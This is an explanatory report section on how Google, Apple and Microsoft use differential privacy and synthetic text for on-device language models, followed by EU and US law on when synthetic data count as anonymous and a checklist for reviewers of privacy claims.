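Gboard predicts the next word with a small language model on the phone. Google trains this model first on public text and then on what people type. Wu, Xu and colleagues tried to make the public text more like phone messages in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, to select web pages on topics that people might discuss on their phones, which left about 17% of a 782-gigabyte corpus. PaLM 2-S also rewrote some of those pages as chats and generated other chats from details such as the sender's age, the app and the day of the week. The generated chats had a narrower vocabulary, with only 79% of the keyboard's 30,000 words, compared with 99% for the rewritten web pages.

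Before the private training, the model's accuracy on real users' typing was 22.8% higher in the United States and 19.0% higher in India with the combined text than with ordinary web text. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that the advantage was slight after the private training, although the new model still did better in a live comparison.

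No user's typing went into this text, so there is no ε to report. The text can still repeat anything PaLM memorised from the web. Ponomareva and colleagues consider prompting a public model a practical starting point, but point out that the output is not DP synthetic data and does not reflect the real distribution of private text.

Microsoft's *The Crossroads of Innovation and Privacy* describes the training data for the company's Phi-3 models as selected web pages and model-written text, an approach that "doesn't need real-world personal data". That claim is too strong if the web pages mention real people, for the reasons Tramèr and colleagues gave.

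### DP synthetic data made from user data

Google's clearest use of DP synthetic text is a safety classifier for a language model that runs on phones. The classifier checks each response for inappropriate content, and real examples of such content are highly sensitive. Kurakin and Ponomareva report that Google trained the classifier on a DP synthetic version of its internal examples, which engineers could then filter, mix and add to by hand. Classification is the kind of task on which DP synthetic text has done best in experiments. They give no ε, privacy unit or accuracy for this deployment.

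Apple wanted to improve its email summaries without collecting emails. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes a system much like private evolution, except that the private records stay on people's devices. MacRumors covered the plan in April 2025 in *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence*. A language model writes many messages, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and reports the closest match. Apple learns which messages are matched most often across devices, and can add variations for the next round, such as by replacing tennis with soccer.

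Apple says the protections are very similar to those for Genmoji, its custom emoji. For Genmoji, devices send a random answer instead of the true one often enough that Apple can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. Apple has not published ε for the email system, any measured improvement in the summaries, or the number of times one device may vote, which matters because each vote adds to the privacy loss. In its September privacy notice, Apple (2026) describes the collection of aggregate trends only in general terms.

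The model behind Gboard's proofreading feature is too large to train on phones, so Google trains small language models there with DP and uses them to score synthetic text from a public model. Another model turns the scores into weights, so that text resembling what people type counts for more in training. Xu and Zhang say this weighting model learns to predict how well a proofreading model will do in live use, but they do not say whether the privacy guarantee also covers the live results it learns from.

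Microsoft has published more about research than about deployments. Its overview describes methods covered earlier, such as DP fine-tuning and private evolution, but doesn't mention any product that uses them. Microsoft's *News & features* page lists a DP synthetic dataset about human trafficking, which the company released with the International Organization for Migration. Microsoft's *Putting differential privacy into practice to use data responsibly* describes how Office's suggested replies use DP, without synthetic data, to narrow the set of possible replies.

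Google has also deployed something close to a synthetic summary for Android's Recorder app. It ran an open Gemma model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server whose contents even the operator cannot read. The model labelled transcripts of people's recordings, and only noisy counts of the labels left the server. Ponomareva and colleagues think the same hardware could later help generate DP synthetic data from records on phones. Current systems can reliably train only models with fewer than about 100 million weights there.

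### DP training on devices

Google has published the most detail about the keyboard models themselves. It trains them with federated learning, in which each phone calculates an update from its own data and sends only that update to a server. The server combines thousands of clipped updates, adds noise and applies the result to the shared model. This trains the final model privately without first generating synthetic data.

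*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 such models in at least 15 countries by February 2024. Their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In live tests, the models performed much better than older non-neural models or about as well as earlier models trained without DP. By July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that was trained on user data had a DP guarantee.

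The strongest privacy guarantees needed a great many phones. For Portuguese in Brazil, more than 12,000 took part in each round, about twice the usual number. Each phone could take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds over 14 days. Spain has fewer users, and the guarantee for its model improved from ε = 8.9 to 5.37 and then to 3.42.

These guarantees are stronger than they look next to this report's earlier examples because δ is so small. Google also stated the first Spanish guarantee as ρ = 0.81, which for Gaussian noise means μ ≈ 1.27. Under that guarantee, a test with a 1% false-positive rate could detect a phone's data at most 15% of the time, compared with 25% for ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

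The privacy unit is technically a device, used as a proxy for its user. Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has weaker protection than the published ε suggests. By contrast, when a family shares one computer, the guarantee for that machine covers all of them together. FPF's *PETs Use Case Measuring Digital Literacy with Telemetry Data Using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a case like this, in which the data record usage per machine and do not distinguish between its users.

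### What company reports can show

| System | Role of private data | Privacy unit | ε | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard pretraining text | None | None needed | None needed | 19.0% to 22.8% before private training, slight afterwards |
| Google safety classifier | Fine-tunes the generator | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Apple email summaries | Votes on synthetic messages | Not given | Not given | Not given |
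| Gboard proofreading | Helps to weight synthetic text | Not given | Not given | Not given separately |
| Gboard next-word models | Trains the final model | Device | 0.994 to 13.69 | Better than or level with earlier models |

The keyboard models are good evidence that DP training works at scale for a small model with millions of users, but they provide little evidence about whether a clinic with a few thousand emails could make a useful synthetic corpus. The safety classifier is closer to the clinic's case, but without an ε or an accuracy figure, an outsider can conclude only that Google found the result good enough to use.

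Companies also have little reason to describe projects they abandoned, so readers cannot tell from the successful launches how often the methods fail. Outsiders cannot rerun the comparisons because the data are private. None of these accounts includes the results of a leakage test on the deployed system. Such tests are expensive. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of private evolution, found that a precise audit takes too many runs to be cheap in production. It also found that practical attacks fell well short of the theoretical limit.

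Commercial suppliers of synthetic data often publish even less. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung reviewed the public claims of seven tools and listed only one with a quantified DP guarantee. Some suppliers cite security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company handles data but not whether its synthetic records reveal anything about the original data.

### When synthetic data count as anonymous in Europe

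The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so a clinic could share an anonymous synthetic corpus without its restrictions. However, synthetic data do not automatically count as anonymous under the law.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P) that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying people. The data is not personal for a holder if the likelihood of identification is insignificant, even if it is not zero. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. It had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes. The Court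 also held that the Board should have told these people about the recipient, because the comments were personal data for the Board when it collected them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, applied this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), anonymity is not an intrinsic property of the data. A software company might be unable to identify Bob from a paraphrase of his email, while the clinic could do so easily by comparing it with the original. If the clinic publishes the corpus, it has to consider everyone who might read it, including Bob's neighbours.

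The EDPB proposes treating data as anonymous if they pass three tests: they contain no unique combination of details relating to one person, nobody can link them to records about the same person elsewhere, and they allow no specific and meaningful inference about an individual. Data that fail a test need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

For synthetic data and AI models, the EDPB is especially concerned with the third test. Someone who knows a few facts about Bob might use them to search a synthetic corpus or prompt a model and learn something new about him. If no one can trace where the answer came from, the EDPB suggests comparing the output from the full dataset with the output produced after removing everything about Bob. If the inference works equally well on both, it did not come from his data.

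This is very close to the comparison in the definition of differential privacy. A DP proof limits the difference between the two versions for every person and every possible inference, so it is better evidence than a few trials. The draft also treats general findings much as Dwork and Roth treated the link between smoking and cancer. A bank can learn from old loans that people in a certain situation often default, and apply this to a new customer, without the old data becoming personal data about that customer.

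A DP guarantee can still fall short of the EDPB's test. The test involves removing all data relating to Bob, which would include an email in which Alice tells Carol about his operation. A DP guarantee for everything Bob sent or received does not cover that email. The size of ε matters too. At ε = 8, the limit given earlier for guessing a yes-or-no fact is 95%, which would be hard to call insignificant without other evidence.

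The draft requires protection for every person in the dataset, not just on average. A technique that identifies even one person can make the data personal, provided the attacker has good reason to believe the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which of many guesses is right, so the data pass the test.

There is no official ε for developers to aim for. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft gives no guidance on when to use DP or synthetic data. The EDPB advises organisations to reassess anonymised data periodically, since attacks improve and other datasets leak. This gives DP one advantage, because a correct DP bound will still hold at each review, while an attack that failed in 2026 may be little evidence of privacy by 2030.

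*Processing of synthetic data in AI development for healthcare* (2026), a legal study of when such data count as personal in the EU, takes a similar case-by-case view. In *Navigating the Grey Zone*, a SYNTHIA interview about the study, Vibeke Binz Vallevik says that synthetic health data can very often count as anonymous, depending on how the developer made them and what else the holder can see. She and Serena Elizabeth Marshall recommend considering an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort. The clinic should be careful with motivation. The later EDPB draft warns against relying on a lack of it, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people can be identified by accident. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition either, although it can support technical protections.

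The guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ. Captain Compliance's *EDPB draft guidelines on anonymization and AI web scraping spotlight re-identification risks* (2026) reported that the EU was also still negotiating reforms that could change the legal definition of personal data.

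### Models trained on the synthetic data

The European Data Protection Board said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that people are very unlikely to obtain personal data from the model, through either a deliberate attack or ordinary use.

If the clinic's synthetic corpus is anonymous, training on it should add no personal data from the emails to the downstream model. But the model may have memorised other personal data in pretraining, so the clinic would need evidence about the whole model before calling it anonymous. Even if the model is anonymous, the clinic processes Bob's personal data again when it uses the model to sort his new emails.

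### Making synthetic data is itself processing

The clinic has to process real emails to make the synthetic ones, and the GDPR covers that processing even if the result is anonymous. The EDPB says the clinic needs a legal basis for it, and because the emails concern health, it also needs one of the exemptions for specially protected data. If the clinic makes the synthetic emails as part of an activity it already carries out lawfully, and for the same purpose, it can normally rely on the same legal basis. Training a product for an outside company could well be a different purpose.

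The clinic also has to tell patients that it will use their data this way, and keep records of the method and its tests. It must not call the emails "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone could still identify the people in them. Deleting the originals promptly would count in its favour if it relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, but a clinic usually needs to keep its correspondence. The GDPR still applies to any originals it keeps.

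### Guidance and law in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging DP claims for policymakers and managers as well as engineers. NIST says one reason for the guide is that a supplier might promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. A DP guarantee with any finite ε above zero is too weak to justify that promise.

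The guide arranges what to check in a pyramid, with the most direct measures of protection, such as ε and the privacy unit, at the top. These depend on the layers below, which include correct software and the security of the original data. If a thief can copy the clinic's mailbox, the ε of its synthetic emails will not protect Bob. The guide also describes common mistakes in applying the mathematics. It is advice, and following it does not make a dataset legally anonymous.

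Some US law is much more lenient than the European position. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung cite a 2024 Utah law as an example of statutes that treat synthetic data as non-personal if the data contain no direct identifiers, without requiring any test of what someone could infer from the data. A close paraphrase of Bob's email with his name removed might meet that standard, even if his neighbours could recognise him from it.

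### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

Someone asked to approve a synthetic corpus, or a model trained on one, should request at least the following:

- The privacy unit, and how the developer assigned records to it. This includes the limit on records per person, the treatment of people with several accounts or devices, and the treatment of messages about third parties.
- The total ε and δ for everything released from the same private records. If the clinic publishes a new corpus every year at ε = 1, its older emails could have a total ε of 5 after five years. δ also needs checking. A procedure that published the complete record of one random patient out of 10,000 would satisfy DP with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest $1/n^{1.1}$ for $n$ privacy units, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ here, but a smaller value is safer.
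- The privacy accounting, with the code. The reviewer should check that it matches how the program actually drew its batches, and that it covers every use of the private data, including tuning and the selection of the best outputs. Some parts of modern models also let one record affect the gradients of others in its batch, so clipping no longer limits its influence. Batch normalisation, which rescales each record using averages over the batch, is one example.
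- The audit results, including attacks that failed. The reviewer needs to know whether the attacker saw the generator or only its text, how many canaries the auditor planted and how often each appeared, and how large a leak the test could have missed. Results for small groups should be separate from the average.
- The provenance of the generator. The developer should say what it trained on before it saw the private corpus, whether that included any of the same records, and which outside services received real text. For copyrighted material, the reviewer should also ask how the developer obtained its copies, since the courts have treated that as a separate question from what the model outputs.

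Google's 2024 account of its keyboard models largely meets the first three requests. It states the unit and gives ε and δ for each model, and the accounting code is public. A reviewer of Google's safety classifier or Apple's synthetic emails would first have to ask for ε.
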